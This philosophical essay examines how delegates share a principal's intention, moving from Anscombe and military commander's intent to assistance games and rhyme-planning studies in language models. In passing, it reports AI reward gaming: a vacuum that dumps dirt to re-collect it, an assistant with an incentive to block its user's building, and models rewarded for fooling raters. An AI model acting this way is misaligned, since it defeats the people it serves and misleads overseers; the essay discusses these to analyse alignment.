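Elizabeth Anscombe's hired man, who pumps poisoned water into a house, resembles the soldier in caring only about his job. Anscombe held that an action is intentional only under a description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father. Anscombe finds the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking the person "Why?" The hired man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is filling the house's water supply. In *Intention* she orders these descriptions so that each one gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. If the last description is that he is poisoning the household, then he is moving his arm in order to poison them.

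Anscombe then supposes that the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." In her summary of the passage, she says that his answer falls outside the range of answers to "Why?" by which she has defined intentional action. By her test, he intentionally fills the water supply and knows that he is poisoning the household, but he does not poison it intentionally. This doesn't excuse him, because he is also responsible for what he does knowingly. Philosophers often cite him, however, as someone who poisons people intentionally without intending to.

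Anscombe also asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are, which would be strange. The man's answer is believable only if pumping is his usual job and he does nothing extra to help the poisoning along. If he called a servant away from the well just as she was about to look into it, he would have to explain why. His answer would also mean something different if the poisoner had hired him to pump water that they both knew was poisoned. He might still not care whether anybody died, but pumping poisoned water would be the job he had agreed to do.

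Suppose we ask the soldier and his commander why the soldier is standing at the door. The soldier would say that he is there to keep people out, and that he does this to earn his pay. The commander would also say that the soldier is there to keep people out, but so that the engineers can repair the radio, which will let the troops cross the river. By Anscombe's test, the soldier isn't intentionally helping the troops cross, although he knows he is helping them. But if the job he accepted was to protect the radio, his answers would match the commander's for one more step. How much of a principal's purpose a hired delegate intends may therefore depend on how the two describe the job.

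### A passenger with a train to catch

Anscombe puts her question to the person who is acting, so the answers reveal only that person's intentions. Lusson (2021), in *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology*, argues that we sometimes explain an action by other people's purposes and reasons as well. Suppose a woman gets into a taxi and asks for the station because she has a train to catch. The driver wants the fare and knows nothing about the train. If somebody asks why the driver is going to the station, "because she has a train to catch" seems a good answer. Lusson says such actions have a social teleology, meaning that their purpose depends partly on people other than the person acting.

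Lusson explains this with the concept of vicarious action. People act vicariously if they act in response to somebody's demand and the person who made it knew it was likely to succeed. The taxi driver meets both conditions, since he sets off because the passenger asked him to, and she knew when she got in that taxi drivers usually go where their passengers ask. According to Lusson, this is why her purposes can explain what he does.

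These conditions don't require the driver to share anything with the passenger. He can check the traffic and decide for himself that the fare is worth it, whereas Story thinks delegates normally take up the principal's intention without deliberating. He also need not be able to endorse her reason, which Roth's account of entitlement would require. Similarly, if the soldier who thinks the crossing is a crime guards the door in response to an order, and the commander knew that he would probably obey, then his guarding is still for the sake of the crossing. Both soldiers' shifts at the door have the same purpose, as one would expect.

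The condition about knowledge presumably matters because someone who can count on a demand being met can make plans that depend on it, as commanders do with guards. But it may be too strict. Suppose the passenger asks the driver at three in the morning to take her to a village forty miles away, expecting him to refuse, and he agrees. Her reason for going seems to explain his drive just as well as it would if she had been confident he would agree.

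A more serious objection is that the passenger's reason explains her request but not what the driver is doing. If a man calls a lift to get to a meeting on the fifth floor, one can say that the lift is going up so that he can get to his meeting, but the purpose is his and the lift is only his means of achieving it. A critic could describe the taxi ride in the same way. The passenger asked for the station because she has a train to catch, and the driver went there because of her request and the fare, but this doesn't give his action her purpose. The objection is stronger if the passenger is on her way to rob a jeweller's, because saying that the driver is going there so that she can rob it suggests that he is in on the plan.

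Lusson could reply that the driver, unlike the lift, acts intentionally and understands the passenger's request. His drive already has a purpose, and hers can be a further one. The driver seems to be in on the robbery only because people usually assume that the purpose of an action is also the purpose of whoever performs it. Without that assumption, the journey can be for the sake of a robbery even though the driver is not trying to help with one. This reply seems fair, but it means that we can't infer what a delegate intends from what the delegate's action is for.

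The difference matters in practice when something happens that the orders don't mention. Suppose the soldier hears somebody forcing a window at the back of the building. He is there to guard the building for the sake of the crossing, but he has no interest in the crossing, so he may stay at the door and collect his pay. Shapiro expects this problem with hired workers in general, and says that planners will probably have to give them detailed instructions and may need someone to monitor them. A commander who has to rely on this soldier alone should mention the window in his orders.

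## An officer whose orders no longer fit: stating the purpose behind a command

A commander can plan for some surprises in his orders, but he can't foresee all of them. Armies therefore also tell subordinates what an order is for and expect them to work out the rest when things change. The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* uses the example of an order to take a hill to cover a unit below it. Suppose Colonel Hart gives this order to Captain Reyes. When she reaches the hill, she finds that the unit has moved into the next valley, which can't be seen from the top, and her radio is dead. If she knows only that she must take the hill, she can still do so, but she will protect nobody and have nothing to help her choose a better course. If she also knows that the purpose was to cover the unit, she can look for high ground above the next valley.

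### Orders that leave the means open

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the "desired military end state", the situation the commander wants when the operation ends. The statement should be short enough to remember and should help subordinates get the results the commander wants without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Field Marshal William Slim recalled that his staff wrote all his orders during the war, except for the paragraph on his intention, which he wrote himself.

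The rest of the order should emphasise results and leave the method to the subordinate. Hart would tell Reyes to keep the enemy off the unit until noon, for example, rather than to attack up the north slope at dawn with one platoon in reserve. The Army calls this approach mission command. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, say the term entered Army doctrine in 2003, but a manual from 1993 already required every soldier to know the intent of commanders two levels up.

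Reyes may need to know that much. If the unit has gone back to base, it no longer needs cover, and the purpose of her order has lapsed too. But if she knows the unit was in the valley to keep the enemy away from a bridge, she can consider going to the bridge. As with Joan's dinner, "the commander's end" could refer to any of several ends, and a delegate who knows only the nearest one can still be left not knowing what to do.

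Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864 is a famous example of an order that left the means open. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and push as far as he could into enemy country, damaging its resources for war. He did not prescribe a plan of campaign, but he asked to see Sherman's. Sherman replied six days later with a detailed plan and said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Sherman had understood why Grant wanted all the armies to move together, and Grant could check that their sub-plans meshed before anyone marched.

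The U.S. Army recommends this much freedom only for some operations. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing, while a pursuit gives subordinates more room to decide. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, Moshe Dayan gave Israeli brigade commands a target and a direction and left nearly everything else to them. At one point a brigade watched as two others fought to capture an objective. When a principal has several delegates, their sub-plans must mesh with one another as well as with the principal's, and a delegate in the field may not be able to tell whether they do.

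When orders no longer fit, the Army requires subordinates to act on their own initiative within the commander's intent. They should contact the commander if there is time, and otherwise consider whether acting will further that intent and is worth the risk of disrupting the operation's coordination. In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from where they were meant to form a buffer ahead of a landing by sea. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. German commanders greatly overestimated their numbers, and some stayed in defensive positions. The paratroopers achieved much of the buffer's purpose even though they could not carry out their original plan.

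This duty would give the indifferent soldier at the door a reason to intend the river crossing, just as a bonus for it would, because furthering the commander's purpose would be part of his job.

Commanders also remain accountable for what subordinates do with delegated authority, so Hart would have to answer for Reyes's choice of a new position, although he never intended her to go there. This case, like the drill sergeant's order, weakens Story's argument from responsibility. Story could reply that Reyes is still carrying out Hart's intention to protect the unit.

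### Shattuck's experiment

Lawrence Shattuck, a psychologist at the United States Military Academy, tested how well subordinates can act on a commander's intent when a plan breaks down. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a simulation with four active-duty army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from the brigade above him and worked with his staff to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of his intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote orders for their companies and briefed them back to him.

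An investigator read all these orders and wrote two unexpected events for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer complete its specific mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods report that the battalion commander's statement contained enough information to guide a response in both cases.

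The battalion commanders first said how they expected their company commanders to respond to the surprises. The company commanders then received the same surprises and thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. Each battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether his subordinates' responses matched his own. Former battalion commanders also watched and commented as neutral observers.

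Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of the decisions, or 53 percent, as matching their own. Shattuck and Woods thought that six of these should not count. In three, the company commanders stayed where they were, as their superiors wanted, but only because they had misread the information. In the other three, the superior accepted a substantially different decision because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent.

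Shattuck and Woods were right to exclude the three coincidences, in which company commanders did what their superiors wanted but not because of their superiors' intent. The other three exclusions are more doubtful. The Army considers it more important for superior and subordinate to agree on the outcome than on how to reach it, so a battalion commander could reasonably accept a solution he wouldn't have chosen. Restoring those three episodes brings the total to 14 of 32, or 44 percent, but the battalion commanders still rejected 15 responses outright.

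This was a small experiment, and each battalion commander set the standard for all four of his subordinates, so one unclear statement could have produced several mismatches. Shattuck and Woods had no comparison group that received orders without a statement of intent, so we can't tell whether the statements helped. They also compared decisions without playing them out, and some of the rejected ones might have worked. The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but there was no clear link between time served and whether their decisions matched his.

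### Why the decisions differed

The company commanders who matched their superiors began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed to match them generally didn't mention the statement of intent.

Shattuck and Woods also found more specific problems. One company commander chose a response that his unit could not have completed in the time available. A few would not act until they had more information. Some knew what the enemy was doing but didn't take it into account. Others refused to depart from their assigned missions even when a major event nearby endangered the whole battalion's goal. Shattuck and Woods do not say how many mismatches each problem caused, which matters because only some of these problems suggest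 that the subordinate didn't share the superior's goal. An officer who misjudges how fast a company can move may still have the same goal as the battalion commander.

The statements of intent were partly at fault. The Army taught commanders to include a purpose, a method and an end state, and the method was often very specific. It might allow for an obstacle that somebody had foreseen, but it didn't help subordinates deal with one that nobody had. Shattuck and Woods think a statement of intent should instead define a range of acceptable solutions and let subordinates work out their own within it.

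One brigade commander at an Army training centre in California used a long written statement to tell each unit where to go and what to do there. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the mission, he replied somewhat impatiently that if the battalion didn't get its task right, another task force couldn't get through. That reply would have been more useful than the written statement if the plan had broken down.

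*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* reports a later experiment in which commanders and subordinates ranked possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task. When missions changed unexpectedly, their rankings agreed more if the commander's statement had given the values for setting priorities than if it had prescribed particular actions.

A purpose may not be enough either. The Modern War Institute warns against orders such as "take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers", because they contain two priorities without ranking them. Reyes could know that Hart wants her to protect the unit and keep her company safe, and still not know whether to cross open ground to reach a better position. To decide as he would, she needs some idea of what he would give up to protect the unit.

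Hart could try to avoid the problem by keeping in touch with her. But Berntsen and colleagues, who studied the US armed forces from 1989 to 1993, associate new networks with lower trust between levels of command. Senior officers could see more of the battle, but as a result they and their subordinates might understand it differently. Equipment that soldiers used themselves, such as night-vision optics, mostly supported initiative.

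### A plan with gaps or no shared plan

While everything goes as expected, a delegate who intends only the ordered act can behave just like one who also intends its purpose. A change of circumstances can reveal the difference, because once the act stops serving the purpose, only the second delegate has a reason to do something else. But this is an imperfect test of whether a delegate shares the purpose. Three company commanders seemed to pass it because they had misread the situation, and others may have failed only because they were poor tacticians.

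On Bratman's account, Hart's plan was partial. He had not decided what Reyes should do if the unit moved, because the possibility hadn't occurred to him. The battalion commanders' plans were probably partial too, since they said what they expected only after reading about the surprises. Each was filling a gap in his own plan, while his company commanders were filling it separately. They could have filled it differently and still have shared the partial plan, just as Joan might have gone to a different shop from Peter. Bratman requires only that the sub-plans mesh, so we should ask whether the superior could carry on with the rest of his plan after the subordinate's decision.

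A subordinate can share a commander's intention without sharing all his dispositions to respond to surprises. One could object that the battalion commander's intention already covered the surprise, because he was disposed to respond to it in a certain way and Bratman allows the content of an intention to be tacit. But an experienced officer has so many such dispositions that hardly anyone would share his intention if they had to match them all. Shattuck and Woods come close to requiring this when they say that commanders should "impart their presence", so that subordinates respond as the commander would if he could see what they see. Matching the commander this closely may still be a sensible aim for training.

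Bratman's account implies a harsher judgment of the company commanders who stuck to their missions. They had learned that the battalion's larger goal was in danger but didn't look for another way to protect it. Either they didn't intend that goal, or they did and were irrational not to look for new means to it. If they never mentioned the goal while thinking aloud, that is some evidence that they didn't intend it.

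Roth's idea of entitlement separates the cases differently. On his view, Reyes could take the hill for Hart's reason without knowing that reason. If she didn't realise that the unit had moved, she would be acting on Hart's intention but failing to carry it out, like the driver who misheard the guide and turned right. Similarly, a company commander who misread a report could still be acting for the battalion commander's reasons.

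But if Reyes knows Hart's reason and can see that the valley is empty, she can't be taking the hill to cover the unit, because she knows it has gone. Similarly, a driver who understands the guide's plan can't be turning left to take a street he knows is closed. The company commanders who stuck to their missions may also have stopped acting for their superiors' reasons after the surprise, even if they had been acting for them until then.

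Reyes's entitlement to rely on Hart's thinking also doesn't settle what she should do next, because he hasn't thought about the next valley. Unlike Roth's driver, who can ask the guide, Reyes can't ask Hart, so she has to deliberate for herself, with his reason in mind. She can still act directly on his decision that the unit should have cover, because the move gives her no reason to reconsider it. If she chooses a ridge that Hart would not have chosen, they may still share the intention to protect the unit, because he left the choice of ridge open.

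## A machine that must learn what its principal wants: the paperclip game

Colonel Hart gave Captain Reyes an order and told her what it was for. A delegate might get neither, and have to work out what the principal wants by watching her. An assistance game models this situation mathematically, with a person as the principal and a machine as the delegate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) because people are bad at writing down exactly what they want. For example, if a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for every bit of dirt it picks up, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. A 2014 model had treated the person as part of the machine's surroundings, but in the 2016 model she is a player too, so she has a reason to teach the machine.

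### The rules

At each step of an assistance game, the world is in some state s, the person takes an action h, and the machine takes an action m. Both then receive the same payoff, r(s, h, m; θ). The parameter θ represents what the person wants, and only she knows it. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible value of θ, and the person knows this prior. Each player sees what the other does. The person can therefore base her actions on both θ and everything that has happened so far, while the machine can use only what has happened.

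Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the model with a game about office supplies, which Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, retells with a person called Harriet. A paperclip is worth t to her and a staple is worth 1 − t, so p paperclips and q staples have a payoff of tp + (1 − t)q. The machine starts by treating every value of t between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The machine sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

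If Harriet were working alone, she would make two paperclips whenever t was above 0.5 and two staples whenever it was below. She would have no reason to make one of each unless t was exactly 0.5. Suppose the machine expects this behavior. If it sees her make two paperclips, it infers that t is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Making 90 paperclips then has an expected payoff of 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixture. If it sees her make one of each, it infers that t is 0.5, so the mixture is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

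Harriet can work this out too, so she can predict how the machine will respond to each of her moves:

| Harriet makes | The machine makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92t |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) |

She should make two paperclips only if 92t is more than 51, so t must be above 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, she should make two staples only if t is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these thresholds, she should make one of each. If t is 0.49, for instance, making one of each earns her 1.00 directly, compared with 1.02 for two staples, but it raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

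Harriet has now changed her strategy, so we have to check that the machine's replies are still the best. The payoff is linear in t, so the machine only needs the average of the values that remain possible. After two paperclips, t lies between 0.554 and 1 and averages about 0.777. Ninety paperclips are then worth 69.9 on average, the mixture 50, and 90 staples 20.1. After one of each, the average is 0.5, and the mixture is still the best reply, worth 50 against 45 for either alternative. The machine has no reason to change its replies, so Harriet has no reason to change her strategy again, and the two strategies are in equilibrium.

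Russell says that the machine now acts as it would if it knew Harriet's preferences exactly, which is very nearly true. A machine that knew t would make 90 paperclips only if t was above 5/9, or about 0.556. If t is between 0.554 and 0.556, Russell's machine makes 90 paperclips when the mixture would have been slightly better. Counting the matching gap for staples, this happens for about one value of t in 400.

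### A code that could have been different

Harriet's first move produces office supplies and also gives the machine information about t. Teaching of this kind is common in assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences and compared two kinds of demonstration. A demonstrator who just did the task well went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the machine learned little about the rest of the map. The machine did better after demonstrations designed to teach. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in larger games too, the machine served the person better when it interpreted her behaviour as teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe games in which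 several actions would advance the task equally well, so the person's choice among them can reveal her goal in a single move.

Teaching works only if the machine interprets the lesson as the person means it. A reversed code also passes Russell's test for an equilibrium in the paperclip game, although he says there is only one. Suppose the machine answers two staples with 90 paperclips, and two paperclips with 90 staples. Harriet should then make two staples when t is high, because this earns 2(1 − t) + 90t, which is more than 51 whenever t is above about 0.557. The machine's reversed replies are also best, given what she does. The pair earn about 68.3 on average with this code and 69.3 with the ordinary one, but neither player can do better by abandoning it alone. If Harriet used the ordinary code and the machine used the reversed one, then with t at 0.9 she would make two paperclips, the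 machine would make 90 staples, and they would earn 10.8 instead of 82.8.

Russell avoids the reversed code by starting from what Harriet would do alone, a natural starting point for both players. Other games have no such obvious starting point. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who meet repeatedly and must develop a code by observing each other's actions. The person's preferences may change from round to round. They give efficient learning methods with which the pair's average payoff eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would achieve. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. Although the players have identical interests, they learn faster if they agree beforehand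 on how to translate sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the machine.

### The same payoff without the same end

Harriet and the machine receive the same payoff, but they don't have the same end. A robot that watches someone's morning routine should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Russell makes the same point about a domestic robot in a vegetarian household. It won't cook meat for the family, but it will cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow it for a dinner party. Its only fixed end is that people get what they prefer. Likewise, the machine has no goal of making paperclips that would remain if Harriet stopped wanting them.

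Unlike the guard who works only for the pay, the machine has a reason to do anything that raises Harriet's payoff, including things she has never thought of. It is built to serve her end, although nobody tells it her end, her plan or her reasons. It learns only which of three ranges t is in, not the exact value. If t is 0.8, the machine behaves the same whether that is because she has reports to bind or because she likes the look of paperclips.

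It is also unclear whether Harriet has an intention that the machine could share. The number t describes her preference, and a preference ranks outcomes without settling on one. Harriet does decide what she will make herself. She may also intend that the two of them make 92 paperclips, and that they do so because the machine draws the right conclusion from the two she makes first. If so, she meets her half of Bratman's requirement that intentions interlock.

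The equilibrium doesn't show that the machine meets the other half, since Bratman's Stranger on Fifth Avenue was in equilibrium with two people he wasn't walking with. The machine is friendlier than the Stranger, but only because of how it ranks outcomes, and Bratman doesn't count such a ranking as a commitment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the machine acts only on the current state and its current beliefs about θ. Such a machine doesn't need its earlier decisions, so it doesn't need intentions as the planning theory understands them. A real machine, like a person, can't work everything out on the spot, so it might need plans even though an ideal player doesn't.

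### Being told and working it out

Story's view that a principal can pass an intention to a delegate applies to directives, and Harriet gives none. But when t is 0.49, she makes something she would not have made alone, because she expects the machine to learn from it. Russell calls the resulting code a language. So we can ask whether Harriet, by making two paperclips, tells the machine a fact about t or passes on a decision that it should make 90 more.

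In the game as Russell describes it, we can't tell whether the machine has taken up Harriet's decision to make paperclips or has only learned what she values, because it makes 90 paperclips either way. Suppose that after Harriet has moved, the machine develops a fault and can make at most 60 paperclips. If it had taken up her decision, it would make 60, or perhaps ask her what to do. If it has only learned that t averages 0.777, it will calculate that 60 paperclips are worth 46.6 and switch to 50 paperclips and 50 staples. Russell's machine would switch. It decides for itself, using Harriet's move as evidence, so in Roth's terms it forms an intention afresh, if it forms one at all. Harriet's move is closest to what David Enoch calls epistemic reason-giving, because the machine already had a reason to make whatever she valued, and she let it know what that was.

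Russell thinks machines should treat explicit orders in the same way. He imagines Harriet at a petrol station in the desert, telling a robot to fetch her a cup of coffee. The station has none, so the robot goes to a town two hundred miles away and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup. Russell thinks the robot should have treated the order as information about Harriet's preferences. Her request suggests that she believes there is coffee nearby at a reasonable price, and if there isn't, the robot should tell her. Perhaps she only needs perking up and would be just as happy with tea. A sensible person would respond this way, as Reyes did when she found the valley empty. But Roth and Story can explain that response too, since they allow a delegate to drop a transmitted intention when circumstances change.

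Roth disagrees with Russell about authority. In one of Russell's examples, a robot could book Harriet a hotel room. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. If the robot explains its plan and waits, there is a 40 percent chance that she will stop it, for a payoff of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she will approve, for an average of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking at once. The robot defers to Harriet because she knows something it doesn't, so if it were certain of her preferences, it would gain nothing by waiting. This resembles Raz's idea that authority is justified when it helps people act on reasons they already have. On Roth's view, by contrast, an employee who is sure what the boss would decide may still not be in a position to decide it.

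A machine that infers preferences can also discover only those that its prior allows. In one of Russell's examples, the machine's prior limits the value of a paperclip to Harriet to between 25 and 75 cents, but she actually values it at 12 cents. The more the machine observes her, the more probability it assigns to 25 cents. A directive, by contrast, can give a delegate a goal it had never considered, provided the delegate can understand the words.

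### Building houses with a partner

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, most with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for every correct change to a block and lose a point for every incorrect one.

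A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next actions, and used these predictions to search for good moves. They tested the resulting assistant with a simulated person modelled on recordings of five people building houses. The simulated person needed an average of 245 actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26 percent of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, saved only about four actions and built 3 percent.

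Real players then built the same house alone and with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the new assistant an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra layer. Breaking a block, like making Harriet's two paperclips, did part of the work and also showed the assistant what the player wanted.

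Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The assistant would then be in much the same position as the Stranger. The shared payoff is valuable because it removes that incentive, even if it doesn't amount to a shared intention.

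### Assistants that people talk to

Most people who give a machine a goal now describe it in words to an assistant built on a language model. Developers usually train these models partly on human ratings of their responses. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rating one response at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant and rewards it for fooling the rater. They suggest training language models through assistance games instead but leave this for future work.

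*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to existing language models without retraining them. Its system, REVOIR, writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing one. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

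In one test, the system planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for users with unstated preferences, such as a liking for non-dairy milk. Given sample profiles of users, it satisfied between 56 and 59 percent of these preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the system asked less when users could correct it afterwards, as a sensible delegate would. The users in both tests were themselves language models, so the results don't yet show how well it would understand real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the hidden parameter the user's "intent", but a liking for non-dairy milk is a preference, like Harriet's t.

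Ordinary assistants fit the model less well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that language models trained to reason before answering asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to compose an answer. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models that handle both images and text to ask for clarification when uncertain which object a description referred to. The models often failed to ask, even in these simple tasks. Training can help. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes models that learned to choose between guessing, asking and hedging according to the penalty for each, though they did not learn to infer a user's preferences over time.

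Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that most current AI agents start work when they receive a concrete request, command or other trigger, and don't decide for themselves whether anything needs doing. Their users state the goal in words and leave the agent to infer whatever the words omit, so they are more like Colonel Hart than Harriet.

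## A language model that plans the end of a line of verse: is there an intention to share?

Bratman's account requires the delegate to intend the joint activity, and Roth's requires the delegate to intend the act that the principal decided on. If an AI agent has no intentions, it can serve its user's purpose as a lift serves a passenger's, but it cannot share an intention with the user on either account.

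Most AI agents run on a language model, which produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Although developers train it to predict the next word, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that such a model plans ahead in at least one small task, writing a rhyming couplet.

### How the researchers found the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced a sensible line and found a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have selected "rabbit" first and produced a line that led to it.

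A single neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute model that approximates the original using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which activated features for the candidates "rabbit" and "habit". These features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

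This tracing describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by altering Claude's own activity. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.

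They also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 percent of them. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare" rather than "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the substitute may have had no feature for the planned word. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The couplet therefore shows that a model can plan this way, but not how often models do.

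### The same question in other models

A model can contain information about a coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore tested whether they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at a given point much better than from its activity elsewhere. In a stricter test, they replaced that activity with activity from a run aimed at another rhyme and checked whether the output switched to that rhyme. They tested three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They could read the rhyme at the line break in all three families, with a stronger signal in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that signal to produce the rhyme.

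*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two smaller models. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the break after the first line, but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it isn't active at line breaks, and altering the model's activity there doesn't change the rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines whether changing a line's ending also changes the words before it. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers could change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. When the researchers removed the last word and had the unaltered model finish the line, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. These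 models seem to select an ending in advance, but unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, they don't seem to adapt the earlier words to it.

### What an intention does, over one line of verse

On the planning theory, an intention settles a question, prompts a search for means, rules out conflicting plans and resists reconsideration. Of these four features, the couplet gives the best evidence for the search for means. The words before "rabbit" have to lead up to it for the line to make sense, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a comparison that did this. When the researchers changed the target ending, the model restructured the line to fit. The Qwen-3 models did much less of this restructuring.

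It is less clear whether the model had settled on "rabbit". At the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, so the choice had narrowed but was still open. By the time the model wrote "like", it was already building the line towards "rabbit". That doesn't establish that it had settled on the word, because a person can also lean towards an option, and even start preparing for it, before deciding.

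The experiment doesn't show that the model rules out conflicting plans. The candidates had to rhyme with the first line, but that line was already written, not another plan. A better test would be to ask for a longer poem whose fourth line must end in "rabbit", and check whether the model avoids ending the second line with that word. The poem about the moon may even be evidence that the model doesn't rule out conflicting plans, because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and a poet who intended to write a couplet would have rejected it. But the researchers had artificially strengthened "green", which may have overridden whatever would normally exclude it.

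The experiment also doesn't show resistance to reconsideration. The planned word affects the whole line because a language model's activity at the line break stays fixed once the model has processed it, and the model can draw on that activity when it produces later words. No new consideration comes up partway through the line to test the plan. Suppressing "rabbit" is more like making a poet forget their chosen word than giving them a reason to change it, so it doesn't show how firmly the word was chosen.

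### What a longer task would have to show

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested an AI agent on a longer task, setting up a working web server with a login system despite missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings that they introduced. Over fifty trials, the agent never replaced its goal, even when it gave up. When a command failed, it tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and hardly ever just repeated the command. It completed the task more often when all the kinds of failure occurred at once than when the failures were mild, apparently because small repairs no longer worked and it had to start again with a new design.

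This is good evidence that the agent searched for means over many steps. It is weaker evidence that the agent was committed to its goal, because nothing tempted it to do anything else and it presumably had its instructions available throughout. The fifty trials also showed no change of goal, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiment and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering.

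To test the other roles of intention, researchers would need a task in which the agent makes a decision early and has reasons to revisit it later. Suppose an agent has one night to move a company's records to a new system, and decides to move the customer files before the invoices. A planner would normally keep to that order even if it later noticed that the opposite order would have been slightly quicker, but it would switch if it learned that the disk holding the invoices was failing. It would also avoid scheduling a backup while the customer files are moving. An agent that chose each step afresh might finish the job just as well, but it would have no reason to stick to the slower order.

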